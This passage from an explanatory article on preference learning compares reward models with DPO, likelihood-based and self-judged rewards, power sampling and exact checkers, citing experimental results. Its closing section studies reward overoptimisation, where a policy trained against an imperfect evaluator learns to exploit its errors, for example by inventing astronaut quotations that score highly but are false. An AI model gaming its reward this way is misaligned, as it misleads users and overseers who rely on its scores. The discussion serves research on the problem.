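| Two-stage, from the fine-tuned model | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Two-stage, from the DPO model | 59.3% | 59.4% |

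The two-stage route scored about six points higher at both sizes. Extra training doesn't explain this, because the second and third rows involve the same number of policy updates. A second pass of DPO over the human comparisons brought the smaller model to only 52.2%.

The last row is harder to reconcile with the information argument. The DPO model had already learned from every comparison, yet a reward model trained on those same comparisons improved it further. Because an AI judge's preferences are imperfect evidence of quality, Swamy and colleagues also calculated the objective that both routes are meant to optimise, and using the reward model improved that too. However, the experiment covers only one task and fairly small models.

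### Five explanations that fall short

The new pairs contain no new human judgments, so the procedure must somehow make the old ones more useful. Swamy and colleagues considered several explanations.

A policy may learn more from its own answers than from other models'. But the labels on its own answers are only the reward model's predictions, and it isn't clear how predictions based on the original comparisons would help. In theory, one could calculate the best policy from the reward model without sampling any answers.

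Another explanation for the gap is that DPO controls drift from the reference model less well. The KL penalty averages over the answers the policy writes, and DPO's fixed collection may not include them. Swamy and colleagues accept that this contributes to the gap. However, adding an explicit penalty to DPO doesn't fully close the gap, and both routes in their experiment limited drift in the same way.

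The extra pairs might also make it easier to find a good policy even if they are redundant, just as a Sudoku is easier to solve with more squares filled in, although the original clues already determine the answer. To test this, the researchers nearly tripled the number of prompts in the second stage. The win rate barely changed, rising from 56.1% to 56.6% for the smaller model and from 60.8% to 61.2% for the larger one.

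The advantage of using a reward model didn't depend on varied data. The human comparisons covered summaries from many different models, which reward models might use better than DPO does, so the researchers built a narrower collection from the fine-tuned model's own summaries, with GPT-4o choosing the winners. DPO reached 56.8% on this collection, and adding the second stage to the DPO model raised that to 65.2%.

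The last of the five is that separate reward models judge unfamiliar answers better, and they did. They also did better on new comparisons of the familiar kind. At the smaller size, their validation likelihood, a measure of how well they predicted the choices, was 0.593, compared with 0.526 for the DPO model's implicit reward. Training a policy's log-probabilities on the comparisons without a reference model gave 0.567, so the reference model accounted for part of the difference. Why separate reward models judge better still needs explaining, because the networks had the same starting point and the same data.

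### An evaluator that is easier to learn than a policy

Swamy and colleagues keep the explanation based on the generation–verification gap, which is that recognising a good answer can be much simpler than producing one. In a maze, for example, an evaluator only needs to check that a finished path reaches the exit without crossing a wall, while a policy needs to know the right direction at every junction.

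The same applies to text. A reward model scores a complete answer, whereas the right probability for a first word such as "Astronauts" depends on everything that might follow. A policy's token probabilities therefore encode the solution to a planning problem that scoring a finished answer doesn't require solving. Rewards and policies can be converted into each other, but converting a reward into a policy is the hard part.

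Neural networks tend to learn simple rules from fewer examples than complicated ones. With limited comparisons, the first stage finds a fairly simple reward model. The second stage then considers only policies that are best for some simple reward model, while DPO searches among all policies. The equivalence theorem doesn't rule out this difference, because real training doesn't find exact optima and favours solutions that are simple for the network it is training. Swamy and colleagues prove that restricting direct training to the same smaller set of policies would give the same result, under suitable assumptions. They know of no way to impose that restriction except by training a reward model first.

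If this is right, a small evaluator should be good enough for a large policy. The researchers had a policy with 6.9 billion weights write up to 25 summaries of each post, and used reward models of different sizes to choose the best. A reward model with 1.4 billion weights did nearly as well as one with 6.9 billion. Using the larger reward model with a small policy brought no clear benefit. Both results fit the explanation, but they would also occur if the comparisons were too few or too noisy for a larger evaluator to learn more from them.

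The theory also predicts that the advantage should disappear when evaluating is as hard as writing. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways.

First, they shortened the summaries to two words, so that the policy had almost nothing to plan. GPT-4o supplied the comparisons. DPO had a win rate of 21.9%, and adding the second stage raised it only to 23.2%. With full summaries, the second stage had raised the smaller DPO model's win rate by nearly ten points.

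Second, they replaced human preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure of how many words a summary shares, in order, with a reference summary that the model isn't given. To evaluate a summary this way, a reward model would need the hidden reference, and a model that had the reference could copy it. DPO scored 0.354, and the second stage lowered this to 0.352. A second pass of ordinary DPO reached 0.358, so some improvement was still possible.

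With enough comparisons, DPO should catch up. The researchers found that the gap stayed roughly constant when they used smaller fractions of the data. They suspect that closing it would take far more comparisons than the collection contains, but this hasn't been tested.

### Learning to verify without learning to generate

Razin and colleagues dispute part of this account. They compare explicit reward models, the ordinary kind with a scoring layer, with implicit ones like DPO's. They prove that implicit reward models don't have to learn to write good answers in order to recognise them, which rules out a natural explanation for their lower accuracy.

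Suppose a reference model writes correct solutions to a problem with a total probability of one in a billion. Training makes each correct solution 2.7 times as likely and leaves the incorrect ones almost unchanged. At β = 1, every correct solution then has an implicit reward about one point higher than every incorrect one. The implicit reward separates correct from incorrect solutions perfectly, but the model still writes a correct one less than three times in a billion attempts. In general, a gap of δ points between correct and incorrect answers never requires the total probability of a correct answer to grow by more than a factor of exp(δ/β).

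The proof shows that such a model can exist, and training produced one in an experiment. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but computer scientists widely believe that finding one is hard in general. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model, each based on a Pythia model with 1 billion weights, on pairs of correct and incorrect routes. On new networks, the explicit model picked the correct route in 98.0% of pairs and the implicit model in 99.3%. When the implicit model had to generate routes itself, none were correct, even for the networks in its training data.

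### Sensitivity to exact wording

Razin and colleagues trace the weakness of implicit reward models to their reliance on the exact tokens of an answer. Suppose a policy can reply to a question with four words: "Yes" and "No" with probability 0.3 each, and "Certainly" and "Never" with probability 0.2 each. People prefer "Yes" to "No". A training step raises the policy's raw score for "Yes" by one point and lowers its score for "No" by one. After rescaling, "Yes" has a probability of 0.62 and "No" 0.08, while "Certainly" and "Never" have both fallen to 0.15.

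The implicit rewards of "Certainly" and "Never" are therefore equal, so they don't indicate which answer people would prefer. An explicit reward model can rank them correctly if the underlying language model represents "Certainly" much like "Yes" and "Never" much like "No". Training changes its score for an unseen answer according to how closely that answer's internal representation matches those of the preferred and rejected answers. Razin and colleagues prove this difference between implicit and explicit reward models for one-token answers when training leaves the internal representations fixed.

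In longer answers, the effect can be worse than a tie. The researchers trained explicit and implicit models to prefer replies that agreed with a statement over those that disagreed. Both were perfect on the original wording. On paraphrases, the explicit models stayed perfect, but the implicit ones chose correctly only about 2% of the time, because raising the probability of one way of agreeing had lowered the probability of others.

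More realistic tests gave less extreme results. Razin and colleagues trained reward models based on six language models, with 1 billion to 8 billion weights, on a general collection of chat comparisons called UltraFeedback and on a collection of mathematics problems. The table shows their average accuracy:

| Training data | Test | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | New chat comparisons | 75.2% | 64.6% |
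| Chat | Paraphrased or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | New problems from the same source | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics from another source | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Explicit reward models did much better when the subject stayed the same but the wording changed. When the subject changed, implicit ones did as well or better, and Razin and colleagues leave the reason to future work. A developer who wants to judge code with a reward model trained on chat therefore can't assume that an explicit one is the safer choice.

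Explicit reward models also produce scores with larger gaps between them, which can make reinforcement learning more effective. But the larger gaps can't explain the results of Swamy and colleagues, who used only the ranking of the summaries.

### Where the two accounts conflict

Researchers disagree about why explicit reward models are more accurate. Swamy and colleagues say that an implicit reward model has to learn something as complicated as a policy. The Hamiltonian-cycle experiment is a good counterexample, because the implicit model was excellent at judging answers even though it was useless at generating them. The difficulty of generating a good answer therefore doesn't by itself make an implicit reward model inaccurate. But this was only one artificial task, so complexity may still matter for ordinary text.

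The accounts are compatible on the policies that training produces. Razin and colleagues accept that a generation–verification gap may explain why DPO policies often do worse than two-stage ones. Their implicit model shows how a policy can fit comparisons almost perfectly without learning to write good answers. A two-stage method would also fail on that task if the policy never sampled a correct route for the evaluator to reward.

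A result from Swamy and colleagues also suggests that the benefit doesn't come entirely from having a separate network. When they sampled several summaries from a DPO policy and chose among them using the policy's own implicit reward, the win rate went up, so the policy could pick out better summaries than it usually wrote. A separate reward model was still significantly better at ranking them.

The two tests in which the advantage disappeared don't settle which account is right. ROUGE-L counts exact words, so sensitivity to exact words should do little harm in that test, and both accounts predict a small difference. The result for two-word summaries may be consistent with Razin and colleagues' proof that implicit reward models can fail even on one-token answers. The proof concerns words that never appeared in training, and tens of thousands of short summaries probably include most of the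 useful words.

On either account, a separate reward model helps because of how networks learn from limited data. More comparisons, or a form of DPO that depended less on wording, could reduce its advantage. On this evidence, a separate reward model is often the better way to use comparisons, but it isn't necessary.

### What model builders disclose

Developers often combine the two methods. *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (2026) describes iterative DPO, in which an explicit model trained on human comparisons labels the policy's new answers. DPO then trains the policy on those labels. Iterative DPO consistently did better than DPO on a fixed collection, but repeatedly generating and labelling answers takes a lot of computation. Razin and colleagues list other uses for reward models, such as filtering training data and choosing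 among several answers when a model is in use.

Swamy and colleagues say that the developers of the most capable models almost always train a reward model and then use reinforcement learning. One of their examples, Meta's Llama 3, doesn't fit well. Meta reported in 2024 that it used a reward model to select answers for fine-tuning, then used DPO instead of reinforcement learning. Meta also tried PPO but found that DPO needed less computing and performed better, especially at following instructions.

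In 2025, Meta said it had trained Llama 4 with online reinforcement learning followed by a light round of DPO. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported using exact checks to train its R1 model on reasoning, and reward models for general helpfulness and harmlessness. For Qwen3, Alibaba also reported using a reward model trained on human preferences. The Allen Institute for AI trained Olmo 3 with DPO before reinforcement learning. It did not train a reward model for the DPO stage, and instead treated a large model's answers as preferred and a much smaller model's answers as rejected.

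OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish much less about how they train their leading models, so outsiders can't tell how much that training still depends on a separate reward model.

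## Whether likelihood, self-judgment or an exact checker can replace the learned evaluator

DPO removes the separate reward model but still needs people to compare answers. Some proposals would avoid the comparisons too. A developer could score an answer by its probability under the model, ask a model whether the answer is good, or run a program that checks it.

### The reward implied by next-token scores

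Inverse reinforcement learning takes an expert's recorded actions and looks for a reward that would explain them. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) proved in *Generalist Reward Models* that ordinary next-token training already solves one version of this problem, with the people who wrote the training text as the experts.

A language model computes a raw score for every token in its vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing by the total. The inverse method looks for a function Q that rates each possible next token by the reward it brings now and later. It assumes that experts choose tokens with probabilities proportional to e to the power Q, so the best Q makes their actual choices most probable. Next-token training adjusts the raw scores to make those same choices most probable under the same formula, so the trained scores are a solution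 for Q.

The value V of a partial text s is the logarithm of the total that the model divides by. The reward for one token is its Q minus the value of the text it leads to. Since log p(token | s) equals Q minus V(s), this comes to

r(token) = log p(token | s) + V(s) − V(s + token)

Over a whole answer, each intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. These terms cancel, which leaves

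r(answer) = log p(answer | prompt) + V(prompt)

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when answers are compared, as log Z did in DPO. The implied reward therefore ranks answers by likelihood alone.

In the moon-landing example, the base model assigned a probability of 0.70 to "Please explain the big bang" and 0.25 to "Astronauts landed a lunar module". The implied reward is therefore 1.03 points higher for the first answer. The Bradley–Terry formula then predicts that people would prefer that answer 74% of the time, although it doesn't answer the request.

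### Whether the authors were near-optimal

The reward found in the proof explains what the writers wrote. Li and colleagues treat it as a measure of what readers want by assuming that the writers chose their words optimally for the true reward, apart from some randomness. But any distribution over texts is optimal in this sense when the reward is its own log-probability, so the assumption has content only if that reward matches readers' preferences.

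This is hard to believe of a large collection of web pages. Someone who wrote a list of classroom exercises, for example, wasn't trying to answer a six-year-old. Li and colleagues themselves explain that an answer gets a higher reward if it occurs often in the training data, so a common misconception gets a high reward.

The assumption also implies that the most probable text is the best one, but in Stahlberg and Byrne's study, the most probable translation was empty for half of the sentences.

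Even if the assumption holds, the accuracy of the implied reward depends on the model's fit. Li and colleagues prove that the error in its predicted preference between two answers is at most half the answer's length times the largest error in any token's log-probability. For answers of 100 tokens and a largest error of 0.01, this bound is 50 percentage points. That is a worst case, but the bound gives little assurance about long answers.

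The assumption is more plausible after fine-tuning on well-chosen examples. *Beyond Imitation* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025) proved a similar result for that setting. Because raw log-likelihood favours short answers, the researchers subtract the log-probability that a copy of the model saved halfway through fine-tuning assigns to the same answer. The reward measures how much more likely the second half of fine-tuning made that answer.

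The researchers illustrate the reward with a question about a woman who earns $10 an hour and 1.2 times that for five hours of overtime. When they changed 1.2 to 2.2 in a correct solution, the reward for the changed digit fell, while most other tokens kept similar scores. Training on this reward produced better results than fine-tuning alone in tests of instruction following.

### How well the implied reward works

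Li and colleagues tested their reward on RM-Bench, a collection of paired answers. They read the probabilities from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and compared this method with several trained reward models and with asking Qwen itself whether each answer was correct. The last row shows the trained reward model with the highest average.

| Evaluator | Average | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Hardest pairs |
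|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer | 70.2% | 84.7% | 56.7% | 53.2% | 49.4% |
| Probability of "Yes, it is correct" | 64.6% | 60.1% | 58.5% | 36.8% | 57.8% |
| Trained reward model | 70.1% | 69.5% | 60.6% | 54.5% | 46.6% |

Likelihood matched the trained reward model on average and did much better on chat. However, the likelihoods came from a model that Alibaba had already trained to follow instructions, so the result doesn't show that a base model contains an equally good evaluator.

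The reward also depends on the prompt, so someone still has to decide which instruction describes a good answer. On comparisons that reflected academic preferences, the reward was higher for the preferred answer 77% of the time when the prompt asked for an academic style, and 30% of the time when it asked for an entertaining one.

In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues did use a base model. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on its own implied reward, which raised its average score on five mathematics benchmarks from 33.0 to 38.8. In one example, the original model drifted into nonsense and Python code, while the trained one gave a clear solution. Their theory predicts that a second round would add nothing, because the new policy would already be optimal for its own reward. They also warn that the method could amplify a model's biases.

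### Likelihood as a reward for writing

In *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) tried the same idea on stories, essays and other long texts. They fine-tuned language models on good writing, then used reinforcement learning to favour text to which the fine-tuned version assigned high probability.

This reward discourages variety. Suppose three equally good words could continue a sentence, with probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 and rewards of −0.92, −1.05 and −1.39. A policy that uses them in those proportions earns −1.08 on average, while one that always uses the first earns −0.92. Without a penalty for drifting, the best policy always picks the most probable word. In the experiments, training pushed the models towards formulaic text with less variety and content, an effect Wang and colleagues call triviality bias.

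Their correction adds a bonus for words that fine-tuning made more likely. If p_s is a word's probability after fine-tuning and p_b its probability before, the reward is

log p_s + k × (1 − p_s)^λ × log(p_s / p_b)

The factor (1 − p_s)^λ shrinks the bonus for words that are already nearly certain. With k and λ both set to 1, a word whose probability rose from 0.05 to 0.20 scores −0.50 instead of −1.61. A word whose probability rose from 0.80 to 0.90 scores −0.09 instead of −0.11. The more predictable word still scores higher, but its lead falls from 1.50 points to 0.41.

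AI judges gave these scores to versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct:

| Training | Very long texts | Open-ended questions | Story continuation | Literature and arts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 74.7 | 72.0 | 76.3 | 54.0 |
| Fine-tuning on good writing | 83.1 | 73.7 | 85.8 | 63.1 |
| Then likelihood reward | 84.5 | 79.0 | 84.7 | 64.6 |
| Then corrected reward instead | 86.3 | 81.1 | 86.4 | 67.8 |

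The uncorrected reward still beat fine-tuning alone in eight of nine tests, so likelihood carries some useful information about writing. Removing the likelihood term and keeping only the bonus lowered scores below those for fine-tuning alone.

Likelihood was a poor guide to the best sentences, though. Three AI models picked out exceptional sentences in 10,000 texts. These sentences averaged −1.11 on the likelihood reward, slightly below the −1.08 for ordinary sentences. On the corrected reward, they averaged −0.80, higher than the −0.93 for ordinary sentences.

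Even the corrected reward depends on earlier evaluation, because it measures how fine-tuning on selected writing changed the model. During training, Wang and colleagues also included a reference text from the same collection in every group of outputs they compared. They acknowledge that a reward drawn from the model's own probabilities has a ceiling.

### Power sampling

Likelihood has had more success on problems with correct answers, sometimes without any training. Power sampling draws whole answers in proportion to their probability raised to a power α. Setting α = 1 gives ordinary sampling, and higher values favour more probable answers. The two-token example showed why sharpening whole texts differs from sharpening one token at a time.

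*Scalable Power Sampling* (Ji, Tutunov and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which a model is asked "What is 2 + 2?" The model starts by planning 40% of the time and by guessing 60% of the time. Planning leads to the answer 4 in 95% of cases and guessing in 55%, so ordinary sampling is right 71% of the time. Raising each token's probability to the fourth power makes the model start by guessing over 83% of the time and increases accuracy only to 74%. Raising the probabilities of complete responses to the fourth power instead makes planning the more common start and brings accuracy to 86%.

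Nobody can add up the powered probabilities of all possible answers. Karan and Du avoid this with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which needs only the ratio between two texts' probabilities:

1. The model writes a block of 192 tokens.
2. The program picks a random position in the text so far, and the model rewrites everything after it.
3. The program accepts or rejects the new version.
4. After ten such attempts, the model adds another block and the process repeats.

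The probability of accepting a rewrite x′ in place of the current text x is the smaller of 1 and

[p(x′) / p(x)]^α × q(x | x′) / q(x′ | x)

where q is the probability that the rewriting step turns one text into the other. If it is equally likely to go in either direction, the program always accepts a more probable version. At α = 4, it accepts one that is half as probable once in 16 attempts. With enough attempts, the texts it produces follow the power distribution.

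Karan and Du estimate that this takes almost nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. Ji and colleagues' faster method chooses tokens in order. It raises each candidate's probability to the power α, then multiplies it by an estimate of how probable its continuations are:

ζ(token) = E[ p(continuation)^(α−1) ]

The program estimates this factor by sampling eight continuations for each of eight candidates. It works on blocks of tokens and limits how far it looks ahead. For one model, the average time per mathematics problem fell from 2.5 minutes to 0.22 minutes.

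Ji and colleagues compared both methods with GRPO, which had trained the same model on mathematics problems with exact answers. The model was Qwen2.5-7B, a base model:

| Method | Mathematics | Code | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 49.8% | 32.9% | 27.8% |
| Low-temperature sampling | 62.8% | 52.4% | 30.3% |
| Majority vote among 16 answers | 67.0% | 74.2% | 28.2% |
| Original power sampling | 70.6% | 62.2% | 31.8% |
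| Faster power sampling | 70.8% | 75.6% | 34.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 74.0% | 56.1% | 35.4% |

Power sampling came close to reinforcement learning on mathematics and beat it on code, which the GRPO model had not been trained on. Simpler methods account for much of the gain. Low-temperature sampling accounted for 13 of the 21 points gained on mathematics, and majority voting nearly matched the faster method on code.

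### The October 2026 critique

*A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs* (Talwar, Nemeth and Moss, 2026) argues that these programs don't sample from the power distribution. With realistic amounts of computing, they mainly keep the most probable candidates and discard the rest. In one fast variant, 64 texts generated in parallel ended up with only six distinct beginnings among them.

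The researchers built a cruder method for comparison. It generates 16 texts at low temperature, stops every 64 tokens, and keeps copies of the four most probable. With this method, Qwen2.5-7B scored 70.0% on mathematics, close to its 70.6% with the fast variant.

They also asked whether the power distribution is worth reaching. It is the exact solution to a familiar problem, because a reward of log p(y) under a KL penalty gives

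π\*(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(log p(y) / β) = p(y)^(1 + 1/β)

With β = 1/3, this is the fourth power. Power sampling therefore has the same target as reinforcement learning with likelihood as the reward. Talwar and colleagues used this connection to train models directly towards the power distribution, and the trained models came much closer to it than sampling had.

This method gave the instruction-tuned Qwen its best results, 78.4% on mathematics and 41.0% on science, compared with 75.4% and 35.1% for low-temperature sampling. Phi-3.5-mini, a weaker model, gained less from this method than from the fast variant. The base Qwen collapsed into very short answers, and the researchers reported no score for it.

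Length causes this, as it did for the empty translations. A particular 200-token solution with a probability of 0.9 per token has a total probability of about seven in ten billion, while a five-token guess with a probability of 0.3 per token has a total of about 0.2%. Raising probabilities to a power strongly favours the short guess, even if the base model usually writes long solutions. The sampling programs avoid this only because they do not reach their target.

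Using likelihood to choose among a few reasonable attempts therefore improves a base model's answers, but searching for the most likely answer possible is much less reliable.

### Why likelihood tracks correctness better than good writing

Sharpening works when each correct answer is more probable than any incorrect one. *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) describes a case where the correct answer is the most probable, but the model usually answers incorrectly because the incorrect answers have more probability in total. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.3 and seven different mistakes have 0.1 each. Squaring these probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 1 raises accuracy from 30% to 56%. Using the fourth power instead raises it to 92%.

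In open writing, unlike in mathematics, favoring likely outputs can make results worse. Suppose a story has 100 good openings with a probability of 0.5% each, and five clichés with 10% each. Ordinary sampling produces a good opening half the time. Squaring the probabilities and rescaling them to sum to 100% reduces this to about 5%, because the probability of a good opening is spread across many different openings, as the probability of a mistake is in mathematics.

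This probably explains much of the difference between the two kinds of task. A mathematics problem usually has one right answer, and independent mistakes tend to lead to different wrong answers. Good prose can take many forms, and many writers use the same predictable phrases. On AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness with an AI judge, Karan and Du's power sampling raised Qwen2.5-7B's score only from 7.1 to 8.6. For Phi-3.5-mini, it did slightly worse than low-temperature sampling.

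Favouring more probable answers doesn't always help in mathematics either. If the model in the "2 + 2" example had the two answers the wrong way round, raising the probabilities to the fourth power would lower its accuracy from 29% to 14%. *Decoupled Marginal Sharpening for Training-Free Inference-Time Scaling* (2026) notes that the benefit of choosing more probable answers depends on the model and the task. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) says that rewarding confidence works only if the base model already gives good solutions a useful amount of probability and its confidence correlates with correctness.

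In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) studied several rewards computed from a model's own confidence or from agreement among its answers. They concluded that all of these rewards reinforce what the model already favoured. Performance consistently rose and then fell during training, and when it began to fall depended more on the starting model than on the details of the method. Training on small sets of problems avoided this decline.

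When a model trains on its own judgments, a feedback loop can lower its accuracy. In an experiment from *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), a model treated the majority answer among its own attempts as correct and trained on it. Accuracy improved at first, then dropped sharply as training reinforced wrong majority answers. Removing the wrong labels stabilized training, but identifying them required the true answers.

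### Asking for a judgment

A model can also assess an answer after reading it. The probability of the answer is p(answer | question), while the model's stated judgment is

p("Yes" | question, answer, "Is the answer correct?")

The likelihood a model assigns to an answer and its own judgment of that answer can disagree because they depend on different training text. Many pages repeat the claim that a goldfish has a three-second memory, so a model may give that answer a high probability. But pages that discuss whether the claim is true usually call it a myth, so the same model may give "Yes" a low probability when asked if the answer is correct.

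Li and colleagues treat the stated judgment as a special case of their formula, in which the answer becomes part of the prompt and "Yes" is the reply. The assumption that authors are near-optimal then applies to people who wrote verdicts instead of people who wrote answers. On RM-Bench's hardest pairs, stated judgments were right 57.8% of the time, while the probability of the answer did no better than chance, but stated judgments did far worse on code.

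A base model may not answer the question. A program can get around this by comparing the probabilities the model assigns to "Yes" and "No", or by putting examples of judgments in the prompt. Most systems instead use a model that has already learned to follow instructions, and so reflects earlier human evaluation.

Models that judge answers also have biases. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) cites studies of self-preference, in which a model tends to favour its own outputs, and position bias, in which the order of the answers affects its choice. Comparing each pair in both orders can reveal position bias. Self-preference is harder to remove when a model judges its own work.

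### Judging with written criteria

A developer can make the standard for a story explicit by writing criteria, such as a clear plot and convincing characters, and then have a model score the story on each one. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) tested this on short fiction, mainly with Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights.

The first experiment tested whether the model could recognise stories better than those it usually wrote. The model wrote several stories for the same prompt, compared every pair and selected the best overall. GPT-5.2, a stronger model from OpenAI, judged the selected story better than a single attempt more than half the time, and did so more often when there were more stories to choose from. The generation–verification gap therefore seems to exist in fiction too.

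Training on a fixed list of criteria did not reliably produce better stories. The reward rose steadily to near its maximum, but the rate at which GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's did not consistently improve. When the researchers trained on one criterion at a time, performance on that criterion kept improving, but overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined.

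Motwani and colleagues switched from scoring stories individually to having a frozen copy of the original model compare them in pairs, so a story that beat five of seven others on a criterion earned 5/7, or 0.71. They also added a new criterion every 100 steps and gave it half the total weight, with the earlier ones sharing the other half.

Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories, and they preferred the new model's to the original's 70.5% of the time. With GPT-5.2 as judge, the win rates on one fiction benchmark were:

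| Training | Win rate against the original model |
|---|---|
| All criteria at once, scored separately | 57.5% |
| Criteria added in stages, scored separately | 55.7% |
| All criteria at once, compared in pairs | 69.6% |
| Criteria added in stages, compared in pairs | 73.9% |

Most of the gain on this benchmark came from comparing stories in pairs. When every story has a clear plot, rating them separately may give them all the same score, but comparing two still requires choosing one.

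On HealthBench, a test of health advice, the full method improved the score by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for fixed criteria with separate scores. Here, adding criteria in stages mattered more, and separate scores did nearly as well as comparisons. Motwani and colleagues suggest this is because many health criteria, such as whether a reply lists all the side effects of a treatment, are easier to verify.

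The study collected no human preferences for training and used no stronger model as a teacher, so it is good evidence that improving open-ended answers does not require a separately trained reward model. But the judge, a copy of a model that had already received instruction training, was still a learned evaluator, and people wrote the criteria. The win rate also rose with model size, from 54.6% for a model with 0.6 billion weights to 75.2% for one with 14 billion.

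### What an exact checker can grade

An exact checker computes the reward by a fixed rule. For a mathematics problem, the checker can compare the final answer with an answer key. For code, it can run unit tests, which give the code chosen inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones. Lean, a proof checker, verifies that every step of a formal proof follows from the rules of logic.

A program can apply these checks to every answer in a training run, and they don't become less accurate as the policy changes. For tasks with such checks, the strong form of the argument fails, because the developer can get the missing evaluation without training a reward model.

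An exact checker still needs people to work out the answer key, write the tests or translate a mathematical claim into Lean. He et al. describe this as a bottleneck, because harder problems require more expert labour and reliable answers become difficult to obtain once a model matches the experts.

Some methods make checkable questions from existing text. One, described by He and colleagues, turns questions from the web, on subjects such as law and physics, into multiple-choice form. Another rewards a model for correctly predicting the next token of a document. That check is exact and can use enormous amounts of text, but it rewards agreement with the document regardless of its quality.

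A checker also grades only what its rule covers. In the "2 + 2" example, a correct guess earns the same reward as a correct calculation. If the goal is a sound method, the developer also needs to check the steps.

Unit tests can miss errors in the same way. In an example from Karan and Du, models had to write a function that keeps only the strings beginning with a given prefix. The model trained with GRPO wrote a function that checked for the prefix written twice, so it looked for "abab" when given "ab". The benchmark's tests caught the mistake. A test that used only strings without the prefix would have missed it, because the correct and faulty functions would both return an empty list. Unit tests also don't measure whether another programmer can understand the code.

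Lean leaves fewer gaps in the reasoning, but it can't show that the formal statement matches the intended question. A valid proof may also be too hard for a student to follow.

Success on checkable tasks doesn't always carry over to other tasks. GRPO training on mathematics barely changed Phi-3.5-mini's mathematics score, from 40.0% to 40.6%, and lowered its coding score from 21.3% to 13.4%. The reward contained no information about code.

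Motwani and colleagues cite an estimate that 56.4% of real use of language models involves open-ended work, such as advice, explanations and creative writing. A program can check only parts of such work, such as whether a summary stays under 100 words or whether a quotation appears in the source.

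## What happens when a model is optimised against an imperfect evaluator

For work that no program can check, developers usually train the policy on a learned score, and every learned score contains mistakes. The score is usually a much better guide than likelihood to what people want, but where it differs from their judgment, training favours the higher-scoring output over the one people prefer.

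Overoptimisation begins when the evaluator's score keeps rising after real quality has stopped improving. Something similar happened in the fiction experiment with a fixed list of written criteria.

### How selection finds the mistakes

Suppose a reward model scores explanations of the moon landing. Each score is the explanation's true quality plus an error. Quality and error are unrelated, and each follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Because the errors average zero across all explanations, the reward model has no overall bias.

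The answer with the highest score is not a typical answer, however. It came top because it was good, because the reward model overrated it, or both. The more answers there are to choose from, the more likely the winner is to have an inflated score:

| Answers to choose from | Chance that the winner is overrated | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
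| 4 | 80% | 1.46 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 94% | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 99% | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 99.9% | 4.58 | 2.29 |

With N answers, the chance is exactly N/(N + 1). Quality still improves, but only half as fast as the score. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give the general rule for errors of this kind:

real share of the gain = variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error)

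If the errors had three times the variance of quality, only a quarter of the gain would be real, but selection would still never make the answers worse on average.

Quality falls only if the biggest errors favour bad answers. Suppose instead that the reward model scores ordinary answers without error, but one answer in 1,000 contains an invented quotation from an astronaut. The reward model scores these answers 5, although their true quality is −2.

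| Answers to choose from | Chance that the winner has an invented quotation | Winner's average score | Winner's average quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 1.57 | 1.50 |
| 100 | 10% | 2.75 | 2.08 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 4.35 | −0.07 |
| 10,000 | over 99.9% | 5.00 | −2.00 |

Picking the highest-scoring of 100 answers works well, but picking the highest-scoring of 10,000 is worse than picking one at random. Reinforcement learning can cause the same failure with fewer samples per prompt. Once the policy happens to write an invented quotation and gets a high score, training makes such quotations more common in the next batch.

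Gao and colleagues think the fall in quality comes mainly from answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores even when the extra length no longer helps.

When a model is optimised against an imperfect evaluator, the quality of its answers may rise steadily, rise and then fall, fall from the start, or fall and then recover, depending on which behaviour the evaluator's errors reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward model that overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm, because the ranking stays correct.

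### The 2022 scaling experiments

Measuring this effect with people would take a very large number of judgments, so Gao and colleagues instead treated the scores of a reward model from the InstructGPT project, with 6 billion weights, as the true preferences. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion weights, on up to 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and measured the real gain with the gold model.

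The gold score typically rose and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising. The researchers measured how far a policy had moved by d, the square root of its KL divergence from the starting policy. Two formulas fitted the gold score, with constants a and b that differed between methods and reward models:

best-of-N: gain = d × (a − b × d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d × (a − b × log d)

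The constant a describes the early improvement, and b describes how strongly overoptimisation reduces it. For best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b). With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the gain peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples. Halving b would double both the peak gain and the value of d at which it occurs.

The researchers chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000. This makes it more convincing than a formula chosen after seeing all the results.

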